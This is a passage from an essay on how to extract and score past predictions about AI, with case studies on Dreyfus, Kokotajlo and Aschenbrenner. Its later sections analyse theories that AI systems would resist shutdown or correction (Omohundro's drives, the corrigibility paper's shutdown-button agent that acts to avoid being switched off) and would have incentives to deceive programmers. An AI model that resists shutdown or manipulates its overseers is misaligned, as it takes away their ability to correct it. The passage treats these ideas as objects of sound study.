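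Martin and Williams reconstruct Dreyfus's reasoning as an argument by elimination. A program can't search every line of play to the end. Chess also seems to have no shortcut like the one for nim, a game of removing matchsticks in which a simple calculation gives a winning move without search. That left heuristics, which Dreyfus thought could never capture what an expert notices. Martin and Williams call Deep Blue's library a "neglected alternative" because it is missing from these options.

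What did he conclude? Several passages bear on it, and they don't all point the same way:

- He classed chess and Go as "uncomputable games", in a group of activities that he thought digital computers could handle only to a small extent.
- Significant progress with that group, he wrote, would have to wait for computers of an entirely different sort, perhaps resembling the brain.
- He called the attempt to program such activities with methods borrowed from human judgment "doomed to failure", and thought the limit of what computers could do was near.
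- Yet he described the difficulty in chess as "only a practical objection", since in principle a machine could calculate every line of play.

His practical advice fits the pessimistic passages. He recommended that people and computers work together, and suggested that a player who zeroed in and then left the counting to a machine would be formidable. This is weak evidence by the ranking above, but it suggests he expected the machine to need the player.

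Dreyfus's forecast was, roughly, that digital computers relying on heuristics would not get much better at chess. He did not say that a computer would never beat an amateur or a child.

Papert then arranged for Dreyfus to play MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the moves with a single comment, the phrase from page 10, but left out "Still" and the reference to the world championship. Without those words, and printed beside the record of his defeat, "no chess program can play even amateur chess" looks like a claim about what is possible.

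Dreyfus replied that the newsletter had misquoted him and that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. (Martin and Williams date the game to 1967 but list a statement by Dreyfus in the newsletter under 1966, so either one date is wrong or he was already defending himself before he played.) Papert conceded in a footnote that "no … can" could mean either "there is none" or "there cannot be one", but he doubted that Dreyfus had meant it only as a statement of fact. He asked whether Dreyfus would have written it if he had known that a strong program was about to appear.

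Dreyfus was right about what the sentence meant. The word "still" and the deadline show that it described the programs of 1965, so a later program can't falsify it. But Papert was right that Dreyfus used the poor state of chess programs as evidence that the limit was near, and a sudden improvement weakens that inference.

The way MacHack worked is a better objection to Dreyfus than its win over him. According to the Computer History Museum, Greenblatt was an accomplished player and had given the program fifty heuristics drawn from his own knowledge of chess. Dreyfus had called this approach doomed, but Papert reports that it produced creditable tournament play. Beating Dreyfus proved less because he wasn't a particularly good player, according to a remark by Greenblatt recounted on the anthropology blog CASTAC.

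Papert also saw that Dreyfus had never said what would count as a significant development. If MacHack counted, his way of locating the limit had failed, but if it didn't, the "near" limit might lie beyond the ability of most human players. The 1965 paper doesn't settle whether MacHack counts, and an answer Dreyfus gave after the game would not have the same standing as one in the paper.

### From report to prophecy

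The New Yorker was already retelling Dreyfus's claim in June 1966, before the game. As Martin and Williams quote it, the article described Simon's prediction and then reported that according to Dreyfus "computers can't, and won't". Martin and Williams point out that this could mean ever, or within Simon's ten years. Dreyfus was correct on the second reading. Another line in the article kept to his account of existing programs, and Afflictor later used it as the title of a blog post, *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years Has Failed To Play A Stupid Game*.

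A reviewer of the 1972 book for The New York Review of Books evidently also took the story of the program's defeat as a report, because the reviewer complained that such old news was no longer interesting. By 1997, however, Newsweek was writing that Dreyfus had asserted in the 1960s that no computer would ever be able to beat a ten-year-old. Martin and Williams trace this general claim to his sentence about a single game in 1960, in which a child beat an unfinished program.

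CASTAC tells a similar story, in which Dreyfus believed that a computer could not beat even a child. Both Newsweek and CASTAC call him Herbert instead of Hubert. Editors of old manuscripts use shared mistakes like this to work out which copies have a common source. Here the mistake is only a hint that the two accounts may not be independent, since anyone might confuse Hubert Dreyfus with Herbert Simon. If both accounts do go back to one article, they count as only one piece of evidence, along with any other retellings of it.

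Readers sympathetic to Dreyfus have also stretched his text. *AI prediction case study 2* praises him for correctly predicting that the optimism of 1965 would fade, citing his view that decent chess computers were "still a long way off". Dreyfus's paper does suggest something like that, but MacHack was playing in tournaments by 1967. Anyone scoring this prediction should first decide whether MacHack was decent, and apply the same answer to claims by his admirers and his critics.

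The day after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said on television that Dreyfus had once been sure no machine could ever play chess. Dreyfus read out the passage from 1965, then added that he had said from the beginning that computers could, in principle, play world-champion chess.

His testimony is worth checking, and Martin and Williams checked it. They found that he had written in 1965 that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, and that he had described chess as a completely defined system. Together these statements imply what he said on television. But he had also told readers that practical progress was near its limit, and nobody who read the 1965 paper would have expected a computer champion. He was right that people had misquoted him, but his summary of what he had said was too generous to himself.

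### Gaps in the record

The record of even this unusually well-documented dispute is incomplete. Papert's memo is a draft, marked as not for distribution, and its contents page lists an appendix on chess as "to come". In a note, he says he will use an appendix to show that Dreyfus meant one puzzling sentence about chess literally, but the draft ends without it. He may have had a good argument, and he may never have written it down, so the missing appendix isn't evidence for either side.

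Private conversations leave even less evidence of how a text was read. Papert mentions that some people had told him to read Dreyfus's arguments as "literary conceits" with a humanist message, and that others thought it pointless to refute them. These people may have been informed readers, and their views would help show what the paper meant at the time. But the only record of what they said is a summary by Papert, who was Dreyfus's opponent and didn't name them.

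The method also affects prolific authors differently from those who wrote only one paper. A prolific author leaves more clarifications, among which a patient supporter can usually find a qualification that rescues a failed claim, and a patient critic can just as easily find a careless remark. To limit this selective reading, the person compiling the record should decide which dates and kinds of source to include before searching, and keep passages on both sides of each question. A hedge that appeared only in an obscure comment thread shouldn't cancel a confident statement that the author repeated in every essay.

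## Turning an essay into a list of claims with rival readings

People who agree on which documents count can still disagree about what a text predicted. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that forecast human-level general AI by 2027 and an arms race between the United States and China. *How did Leopold do* (2026) presents a scorecard that Anthropic's model Claude produced by going through the essay's "key claims". A reader objected that it neglected the arms race, which was central to Aschenbrenner's argument, and the scorecard then gained a section on China. The clearest miss on this scorecard was revenue. Aschenbrenner expected it to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, but the best figure by then was $60 billion. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* used a different list of eight claims, and the clearest miss on that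 list was the forecast that open-source models would fade. Every verdict in both scorecards may be fair, but they leave different impressions of Aschenbrenner because they started from different lists.

### A procedure that two people could repeat

A second person with the same text and instructions should be able to produce largely the same list. These steps make that more likely:

1. Fix the document. Choose a version, and decide before looking for claims whether footnotes, captions, appendices and the author's later edits belong to it.
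2. Go through it in order and extract every claim about the future, including asides, dull claims, and claims that something will not happen.
3. Copy the author's words first and paraphrase them second. Put any words you had to supply in square brackets, and record the page or paragraph and the date of the version.
4. Give a claim two rows if one half could come true without the other.
5. Check each paraphrase by asking whether it must be true if the original is true.
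6. Write down what would count for and against each claim before looking at what happened.
7. Have a second person do all this independently, and count how many claims you both found before discussing the differences.

The second step guards against selective memory. In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of AI from 2022. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reminded him that he had expected new chip factories too soon, and suggested that people with his views underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo answered that he had also predicted no self-driving cars. A complete list of his predictions would support Collier's generalisation much less than a list with only the factories on it.

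Copying the original words matters because even careful scholars make claims more definite when they paraphrase them. Armstrong and colleagues open their paper by describing Alan Turing's 1950 estimate as a 30% pass rate on the Turing test by 2000. Two pages later, they list it as "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000", which omits the percentage needed to score the estimate.

Several of the steps come from fact-checking. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) describe a program that breaks a chatbot's answer into separate claims. They use the test in step five, and they bracket inferred words because these are less reliable than what the source states. They also show how losing context can distort a claim. Suppose John Smith defends government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles. "John Smith supports government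 regulations" is a faithful extract, but a fact-checker might reject it after finding that Smith opposes regulating healthcare. To address this, they add the missing context and see whether the verdict changes. Likewise, a remark about "machines" in a chapter on chess may need "[chess-playing]" before the noun.

Step four splits a claim only where its parts could have different outcomes, because splitting without a limit produces trivial claims. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California could be divided until one of the claims is that California exists.

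Agreement between readers takes practice. In Metropolitansky and Larson's study, three people judged whether sentences contained a checkable fact. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final round, after they had discussed their disagreements. Judging whether an essay from 2009 implies a forecast is harder, so a low first score is not a reason to abandon the exercise.

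### Types of claim and types of argument

Armstrong and colleagues sort predictions about AI into four types. The examples are theirs.

| Type | Example | When it can be scored |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines and outcomes | Within a decade, AIs will be replacing scientists | On the date, if it is clear what counts |
| Scenarios | If someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow | Once the condition is met |
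| Plans | People can build AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan | Once someone carries out the plan |
| Issues and metastatements | Nobody can build AI without a fundamentally new understanding of knowledge | Sometimes: a single counterexample refutes an impossibility claim, but waiting never proves it |

Predictions with timelines are the easiest to score, but they are a minority. Two researchers at MIRI searched for AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012 and found 257, of which only 95 gave a timeline. A date is little use unless the predicted event is clearly defined. Armstrong and colleagues mention an author who predicted an AI "Omega point" in 2040, which leaves the reader to work out what that means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly criticizes AI timelines in general for being informal and having fuzzy targets.

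Scenarios and plans are if-then claims, which the next section treats separately. Most theoretical writing about AI belongs in the last row, which is also the most mixed. That row includes flat statements of impossibility, claims about how almost any AI would behave, and warnings that something will be a problem. The warnings are often too vague to score. For example, Armstrong and colleagues extract the prediction that "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs" from Lucas's argument that machines can't recognise certain truths about themselves. It's hard to imagine an advanced AI that had no problem at all with self-reference, so the prediction can't be scored until someone specifies how big the problem has to be.

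They also record which of six methods each author uses to support a prediction. A causal model derives the outcome from its causes. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it, as Moore's law does for the number of components on a chip. Taking the outside view means grouping the case with others thought to be similar and predicting that it will go the same way. The remaining methods are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Most authors use more than one method.

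The method behind a claim shows what else belongs on the list, though it doesn't determine whether the claim can be scored. Dreyfus, for example, used the outside view when he described AI research as a cycle of early success, lofty claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. This adds a separate forecast to the list, that the cycle would continue, which could come true even if everything he wrote about chess was wrong. If a claim rests on a philosophical argument, the argument's hidden assumptions need to be listed too. If it rests on expert judgement alone, there may be nothing more to list, and a failed forecast is evidence about little besides the expert's judgement.

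### Writing rival readings

Many rows will need more than one paraphrase. It helps to write a narrow reading, which commits the author to as little as the words allow, and a broad one, which commits the author to as much. A third reading is the weakest claim that would still support the author's conclusion. Often it is the same as one of the other two.

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, listed several problems, including how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Its organisers thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on "one or more" of them in a summer. Armstrong and colleagues judge the predictions "very wrong", because every task proved much harder than the organisers had claimed. That judgement is fair on a broad reading, in which machines would soon do all these things. On a narrow reading, the organisers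 promised noticeable progress on one problem, and it is much less obvious that they failed. The organisers concluded that the summer study was worth holding, and the narrow reading is enough to support this conclusion.

The conclusion of Omohundro's paper on AI drives may need more than the narrow reading provides. Armstrong and colleagues separate a weak claim, that an ordinary AI design *could* develop drives to protect itself and gain resources, from a strong claim that it very likely *would*. They consider the weak claim almost certainly true. The weak claim is enough to conclude that designers should watch for such drives. Concluding that most AI systems will be dangerous unless someone prevents it requires the strong claim, which rests on further assumptions. One is that superintelligent machines would differ in their motives from the many people who don't seek power or try to improve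 themselves. Each assumption should get its own row.

An ingenious reader can always produce another interpretation, so the list needs a rule for excluding some. It should include a reading if someone held it at the time or if the author's argument fails without it. It should exclude a reading that meets neither condition and first appears after the outcome.

Under this rule, both readings of The New Yorker's "can't, and won't" go on the list for Dreyfus, because people could already take the phrase either way in 1966. Newsweek's 1997 version, about the ten-year-old, stays off unless someone finds an earlier source, because Dreyfus's argument didn't depend on it.

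A later explanation can still lead to an admissible reading if writing from the time supports it. In the 2026 interview, Kokotajlo told Collier that the "bureaucracies" in his essay were basically what people now call agent frameworks, in which AI models work through a task in steps and call on one another. In 2021 he had written of systems producing "notes-to-self", and of making models "run longer in bureaucracies of various designs before giving answers". These passages support the part about working in steps, but the part about models calling on one another needs its own passage from 2021.

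The rule also excludes one of the predictions that Armstrong and colleagues drew from Searle's Chinese Room, that an AI project with brain-like components would be more likely to succeed. They got there by assuming that it is harder to simulate understanding without having any, which Searle's argument doesn't require. The added assumption is harmless for their purpose, which was to get something testable out of a philosophical paper. But the prediction shouldn't count for or against Searle unless somebody drew the same inference around 1980.

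The second ground for admitting a reading, that the argument fails without it, is easier to abuse because a defender can always insist that the argument needed whatever turned out to be true. A sympathetic reader and a hostile one could each restate the argument without the disputed reading, and admit the reading only if both find that the conclusion no longer follows. When an author's reputation might sway the assessor, Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber wrote the text. A reading that seems necessary only when the assessor imagines a friend as the author is probably not necessary.

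These rules will sometimes exclude what an author meant, especially if nobody discussed the essay when it appeared. That is a real drawback, but letting people choose a reading once they know which one turned out right seems worse. Rejected readings can go on a separate list.

### Thought experiments and parables

Stories cause the most trouble, because any detail might be part of the argument or might be there to make it a better story. Suppose the imaginary essay of 2009 ends like this:

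> A merchant's clerk had read every letter in the archive, and he answered new ones so well that the merchant gave him the keys to the warehouse. That winter the river rose higher than anyone had ever seen. The clerk wrote the river a polite letter. We shall build such clerks and give them the keys.

The author then recommends studying how machines behave in unfamiliar conditions before relying on them. A reader could take at least three claims from the parable:

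- Narrow: a program that learns only from records will sometimes fail badly in conditions that the records don't cover.
- Broad: no program that learns only from records will ever cope with anything new.
- What the recommendation needs: people will put such programs in charge of important things because they do well on ordinary days, before anyone has tested them on unusual ones.

Hardly anyone in 2009 would have disputed the narrow claim, so getting it right deserves little credit. A program that learned only from old texts and then solved an open problem in mathematics would count against the broad claim. The third claim is mostly about the merchant, and the evidence for or against it is how companies and governments use their machines. An admirer could quote the parable whenever a chatbot gave an absurd answer, and a critic could do so whenever one proved a theorem, without testing the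 claim the recommendation depends on.

The argument depends on the keys but probably not on the winter, so it would be silly to score the author as having predicted a disaster within a year. A detail should become a claim only if the surrounding argument uses it or if readers at the time read it as a claim. This test isn't needed for the last sentence of the passage, where the author leaves the story and makes two plain forecasts.

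Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) includes conversations with Molly, a fictional woman who describes her life through the coming century. Armstrong and colleagues don't treat the story as a prediction, but they take the characters' reactions to imply how real people would react in such situations. From these reactions they extract the claims that people will perceive feelings in AIs and that social ties will hold a mixed society of humans and AIs together. The second claim depends on reading the friendly tone of a conversation as a theory of social order, so by the rule above it would need support from the rest of the book.

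Kokotajlo's essay is written entirely as a story. He told Collier that it was never a prediction in the sense of being confident about every detail. The essay supports this, because its stated aim was a future history as realistic as he could manage. Its details can go on the list of claims, but as parts of his best guess rather than as things he was sure of.

### Letting a language model make the list

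Extracting predictions by hand is slow. Arb Research, which scored the predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, spent about eight person-weeks on the project, three of them after collecting the texts. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave one of Asimov's newspaper articles to a language model, which listed 15 predictions, including 10 of the 14 that Arb had found. Across repeated runs on the same article, OpenAI's GPT-4o listed between 6 and 17 predictions, even on settings meant to keep its output constant, and the newer o1 listed between 12 and 17.

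The most informative test used Kokotajlo's essay. Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, read the sections on 2022 to 2024 and wrote down anything that could reasonably count as a meaningful prediction. OpenAI's o3-mini then went through the text in short chunks, twice, the second time with its first list in front of it and an instruction to find more. Spicer reports 33 predictions on the manual list and 29 on the model's, of which 23 were valid. (The manual total may really be 35. The rows of Spicer's results table add up to 35, but two of the column totals are one too low, and with those mistakes the columns add up to 33.)

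Two of the 23 were predictions that Spicer had missed. One was a remark about 2022 in the section on 2024, and the other, which contained the words "I predict", was in a note that Kokotajlo added the day after posting. If each of the other 21 matches one item on the manual list, the model found between 60% and 64% of what Spicer found.

The model made three kinds of error:

- It merged claims. Kokotajlo's sentence about the biggest models of 2023 covers their size, their cost, the length of their training and their large share of chip production. The model made a single prediction of it and left out the chips.
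- It invented dates. Kokotajlo wrote, in the section on 2024, that China's leaders would bring forward their timetable for annexing Taiwan. The model's version gave 2030 as the deadline.
- It missed some claims altogether. Spicer's examples are that AI systems left to write notes to themselves would drift into gibberish, that combinations of models would still be unreliable at most tasks, and that AIs would not attempt clever deceptions.

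All three missed claims are about what AI would not do. Three examples are too few to establish a pattern, but a list that regularly omitted such claims would make any author look more excited about AI than they were.

The original wording has to stay beside the paraphrase, even for valid items. Kokotajlo wrote that the first major use of AI persuasion "was reducing vaccine hesitancy in 2022". The model paraphrased this as "one of the first" major uses, which is easier to satisfy.

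The instructions may be partly to blame. A prompt that Spicer posted online as jonnyspicer, apparently the one used for this test, tells the model to use its "best judgment" when a text gives no timeframe, so a model that invents a year is partly following instructions. The prompt also tells the model to leave out vague predictions, and its output format includes only the prediction and a year, not the original wording. Its worked example is the 2023 section of the same essay, so that section is a poor test of whether the model can extract predictions unaided.

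o3-mini's knowledge ended in October 2023, so Spicer had it score only the predictions for 2022 and 2023. For extraction the date raises a different problem. The model was trained on data from almost a year after ChatGPT's release, quite possibly including the essay and the comments on it, and Spicer knew how all three years had gone. Their agreement is some evidence that the list can be repeated, but none that a reader in 2021 would have made the same one. Telling the model to forget what happened would probably not fix this. Li and colleagues found that such instructions closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, and suggest that heavily reported events are harder to suppress. Few events have had more coverage than the arrival of chatbots.

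Newer projects differ in whether they keep the extraction of claims separate from knowledge of the outcome. Karpathy (2025), in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, had GPT-5.1 read discussions from December 2015 and grade the commenters for prescience. *HN Time Capsule* (Karpathy, 2025) reports that the whole month took 930 calls to the model and cost about $60. The model compared the comments with later events as it read them, which makes it easy to fill a list with memorable hits. The system dschnurr (2025) built to grade predictions on the All-In Podcast at least stores the speaker's exact words beside a tidied summary, so anyone can check the summary against the quote.

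*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) follows 53 predictions from Kokotajlo's later scenario. Each has a page with the original claim, the evidence on both sides and what would change the verdict. AI agents collect the evidence, and a person approves every change of status. In April 2026 nine could not yet be tested, and these stay on the list as a separate category.

Claims can now be collected from large amounts of text. davegoldblatt (2026), in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, describes a set of 2,218 testable claims from one sceptic's posts, and *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research* (2026) presents 72,070 statements of planned research from 23,113 papers, each linked to its exact place in the text. But the software for the second collection began by looking for headings such as "Future Work". An essay from 2009 that argues from a parable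 has no such heading, and Spicer left open whether models can extract predictions that are only implicit. Until someone tests that, a model is most useful for suggesting additions to a list that a person has already made. The person runs the model several times, because its output varies, and checks each new suggestion against the author's own words.

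## Separating conditional claims from categorical ones

Many claims on a finished list are conditional, though the condition is often hidden in a phrase such as "advanced systems" or "by default". A critic who overlooks the condition scores the author on a prediction the author never made, while a supporter can excuse any failure by replying that the condition hasn't been met yet.

### Five forms of claim

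Theoretical writing about AI uses at least five forms of claim, and different evidence counts against each. These examples all concern whether machines resist shutdown.

| Form | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical | Some machine will resist shutdown before 2030 | 2030 arrives and none has |
| Conditional | If a machine plans ahead to reach a goal, it will resist shutdown | A machine that plans ahead and accepts shutdown |
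| Default | A machine that plans ahead will resist shutdown unless its makers prevent it | A machine that plans ahead and accepts shutdown, although nobody designed or trained it to |
| Possibility | A machine could come to resist shutdown | A sound argument that no machine can, or (more weakly) many serious attempts to produce one that all fail |
| In the limit | The better machines plan, the closer they come to resisting shutdown whenever that serves their goals | Resistance that levels off or declines as planning improves |

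Besides any conditions it states, a claim about what AI systems will do by default applies only if nobody has intervened to change that behavior. AI companies train their models to accept human control, so an obedient chatbot is poor evidence against the claim that AI systems would resist control by default.

Possibility claims are easy to make, so they deserve little credit unless most people at the time denied the possibility. In-the-limit claims are hard to refute because a supporter can always say that any single system isn't advanced enough. Testing them requires a series of increasingly capable systems.

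Phrases like "almost all" also make a claim harder to refute. One exception isn't enough, so testing the claim requires counting the cases, including those where nothing happened.

### Scoring an "if"

Suppose an author wrote in 2009, "If governments ban research on thinking machines, the research will move abroad." The ban is the antecedent, A, and the move is the consequent, C. An informed reader of the period sees a 10% chance of a ban, P(A) = 0.1, and a 30% chance that the research would move abroad if the ban happened, P(C|A) = 0.3. This reader thinks the author is probably wrong.

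Introductory logic courses treat "if A then C" as equivalent to "not-A or C", which is true whenever A is false. Suppose the claim is "If governments ban the research, it will move abroad", and there are 1,000 equally likely futures. In 900 there is no ban, and in the other 100 the research moves abroad 30 times and stays put 70 times. "Not-A or C" is therefore true in 930 futures and has a probability of 0.93, of which 0.9 comes from the futures without a ban. By the same method, "If governments ban the research, the moon will turn green" would have a probability of 0.9.

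A hostile critic can make the opposite mistake and read the sentence as a forecast that both things will happen, which has a probability of only 0.03. The sentence is about what a ban would do, so only the 100 futures with a ban matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the standard formula, which divides the probability of A and C together by the probability of A, provided P(A) is above zero. Here that is 0.03 / 0.1, or 0.3.

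In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti explained conditionals by comparing them to a kind of bet. As Baratgin describes it in *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, a bet on "if A, then C" wins if both happen, loses if A happens without C, and is called off if A doesn't happen. Suppose a winning ticket pays $1, and the seller refunds the price if there is no ban. At 30 cents, the buyer gains 70 cents in each of 30 futures and loses 30 cents in each of 70. Gains and losses both total $21, so the price is fair. At 93 cents, the buyer would gain a total of $2.10 and lose $65.10.

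A conditional claim in an old text ("if A, then B") works like a conditional bet. If A didn't happen by the author's deadline, the claim stays on the list as void, and the scoring formulas in the next section don't apply to it. If A hasn't happened and the author gave no deadline, the claim is still open.

The drawback is that an author who attaches an unlikely condition to every claim never faces a test. Recording the author's view of the condition in a separate row helps. Someone who urges readers to prepare for A must think A has more than a negligible chance, even if they gave no number. Hidden assumptions need the same care. Armstrong and colleagues point out that once a reader uncovers one, the prediction no longer applies to futures in which the assumption is false. The prediction is then more likely to be true, but it rules out less.

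### When nobody agrees whether the condition holds

It is easy to check whether a condition such as "if governments ban AI research" has been met, but harder with one such as "if AI is sufficiently advanced", because two honest people can disagree about whether the same system qualifies.

Let A be "this system is sufficiently advanced" and C be "it resists shutdown". Suppose a theory gives an advanced system a 0.9 chance of resisting and any other system a 0.1 chance, and that nobody knows which kind this one is, so we assign A a probability of 0.5. Out of 100 such systems, 50 are advanced, and 45 of those resist. Of the other 50, 5 resist. That leaves 50 systems that don't resist, and 45 of them aren't advanced.

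So if the system accepts shutdown, someone who keeps the theory will conclude, with probability 0.9, that it wasn't advanced enough. If it resists, they will conclude with the same probability that it was. Both inferences are valid, and neither outcome is counted against the theory.

We can see how much this protects the theory by comparing it with a rival view that gives every system, advanced or not, a 0.1 chance of resisting shutdown. A reader initially considers the two views equally likely, and then the system accepts shutdown.

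- If separate evidence shows that the system is advanced, the reader's confidence in the theory should fall from 50% to 10%.
- If the reader still has no idea whether it is advanced, confidence should fall only to about 36%.
- If the reader decides from the lack of resistance that the system isn't advanced, and calls the bet off, confidence stays at 50%.

The third reader's use of the failed prediction makes the claim untestable. To avoid this, someone has to judge whether A holds using evidence independent of C. They should set the threshold for A before seeing any results, and should then see results about a system's abilities but not about its misbehaviour. For example, they could check whether a system can correctly explain what would happen to its task if somebody switched it off. That shows whether the system has the understanding the theory requires, without showing whether it resists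 being switched off.

If the good behaviour of 2026's models isn't evidence against a theory because the models aren't advanced enough to meet its threshold, their bad behaviour isn't evidence for it either.

### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro posted *The Basic AI Drives* in November 2007 and published it in a conference volume the following February. The abstract claims that certain drives will appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" unless they are "explicitly counteracted", which makes this a default claim. If a goal-seeking system is advanced enough and nobody has designed it to lack the drives, it will try to improve itself, protect itself and its goals, and acquire resources. The claim is strong, with "will" used for the drives in general and "almost all systems" for protecting their goals.

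In a March 2008 talk, Omohundro said that a chess-playing robot "will resist being turned off" (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). The preceding sentence in the transcript contains the condition "unless a chess-playing robot is designed very carefully", so quoting only the second sentence turns a claim about what happens by default into a categorical one.

The talk also helps clarify "sufficiently advanced". Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes "actions in the world" to accomplish a goal, and assumed that it has "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". He held that such systems would face the same pressures however they were built, whether as neural networks or theorem provers. That threshold is fairly low, but the argument also has the system reach its final form "through the process of learning and self-improvement", which is much more demanding.

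Self-improvement matters because of a theorem in economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles. The theorem implies that an agent avoids all such losses only if it acts as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to look for and remove these weaknesses, and described a fully rational economic agent as the limit of that process. This claim about the limit is weaker than the theorem might suggest, because a machine that could lose money in theory but rarely does has little reason to rebuild itself.

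Omohundro listed three exceptions in the talk, including an agent whose goal is for its own stored utility function to have the value zero. These exceptions are part of the forecast because he stated them in advance.

Later restatements are easier to defend. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a chess robot resists an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the self-protection drive to an explicit conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing none, "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". "Should" describes what would serve the goal, which is close to a truism. The earlier abstract uses "will", which makes it a claim about how machines behave, so a fair score has to use that wording.

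Ordinary chess programs don't meet the condition in Omohundro's argument, as the talk defines it, because they consider only moves on a board and have no representation of their own shutdown. Their behavior therefore doesn't test his claim. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a Utrecht University blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, took the argument to cover AIs "of the kind we already have". On that reading, if "advanced" means very good at a task, chess programs refute Omohundro, since they beat every human and don't resist being closed. Omohundro made this reading easier by using a chess robot as his example.

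The AI agents of 2024 to 2026 are a better test. They pursue goals by acting on real computers and can describe the consequences of their actions, so they meet the talk's definition. They mostly don't meet the self-improvement condition, if that means redesigning themselves to serve their current goals better. Their developers also train them against some of these drives, which gives a supporter another reason to say the claim doesn't apply whenever a model behaves well. If any safety training counts as "explicitly counteracted", researchers can't use commercial models to refute the claim and would have to test models without that training.

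### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. The paper is from a January 2015 workshop, but MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced its release on 18 October 2014, so the earlier version is the one to check.

The main empirical claim in "Corrigibility" is again about a default. A system with goals that its programmers consider mistaken "would have an incentive to resist being corrected", because changing its goals would make it less likely to achieve the ones it has. Soares and colleagues limit this claim to "almost all" agents that maximise expected utility, and the problem arises only when an agent has "enough autonomy and general intelligence" to consider resisting. The consequent is an incentive, which nobody can observe directly, so to get a scorable commitment a reader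 has to add that systems with the incentive will often act on it.

Much of the paper is mathematics about an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It earns utility from its work if nobody presses the button, and a fixed payoff for shutting down if somebody does. If the work is worth 10, the payoff is 4, and the chance of a press is 50%, the agent expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If another action would reduce the value of its work to 9 but cut the chance of a press to 10%, the agent expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5 from that action, so it takes it.

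Raising the payoff to 20 creates the opposite problem. The agent expects 15 if it just works, but 18.9 if it spends one unit of work to raise the chance of a press to 90%. Setting the payoff at 10 removes both incentives in this simple case. Soares and colleagues then examined a way to keep the two sides balanced as circumstances change, but proved that the agent would not accept even the smallest cost to ensure that machines it builds also obey the button.

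These theorems are conditionals. If an agent has such a utility function, the conclusion follows. No experiment can refute that, and events can only show whether real systems are like that agent. The statement that a solution "does not yet exist" describes the state of the field, as Dreyfus's "still" does, and is not a forecast.

The conclusion contains two real forecasts. Soares and colleagues thought it "quite likely" that the eventual framework for corrigible reasoning would look nothing like theirs. So it doesn't count against them that nobody builds language models by combining two utility functions, and this arguably fits their forecast. They also expected that it would "be difficult to prevent the default incentives" to deceive or manipulate programmers, whatever the framework turned out to be. This is a substantial claim about how hard the problem is, and not everyone who believed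 in the drives agreed with it. Omohundro said in 2016 that he had seen "no evidence that it's extremely hard" to give machines goals aligned with human values, although simple proposals tended to fail.

Today's models meet half of the antecedent, since they have enough general ability to consider resisting correction, at least in the sense that they can describe doing so. Whether they maximise expected utility is much less clear. Any fixed sequence of choices can be represented as maximising *some* utility function, but this trivial sense of maximising isn't enough to establish an incentive to resist correction. The incentive follows for an agent that compares future outcomes by a stable standard and acts on the comparison. Without evidence of such a standard inside the models, a strict reader should leave this forecast unresolved.

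### Learned optimization

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, hedged far more. Training a neural network is a search for settings that score well on an objective. They asked whether the trained network might itself carry out a search, with an objective that differs from the one used in training. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. They were sure that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, wrote that "whether future systems might is unknown", and described their work as "still only speculative". They made no categorical forecast that AI would turn out this way, so neither critics nor admirers should score them as if they had.

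"Risks from Learned Optimization" makes conditional claims with an unusually exact antecedent, which is that a model is an optimizer. An optimizer searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Behaviour alone can't establish this. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. This definition separates the antecedent from the consequent better than "sufficiently advanced" does, since nobody can infer an internal search from misbehaviour alone. But it also makes the antecedent hard to judge, as Hubinger and colleagues admitted, because tools for looking inside networks were limited and "optimizer" lacked a general and precise definition.

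One claim is that if somebody trained a straightforward network to play chess well without a built-in search, the network "plausibly would have to learn" something like a search of its own, given reasonable limits on computing power. A strong network of this kind with no internal search would count against the claim, but the penalty should be modest because the claim is hedged with "plausibly."

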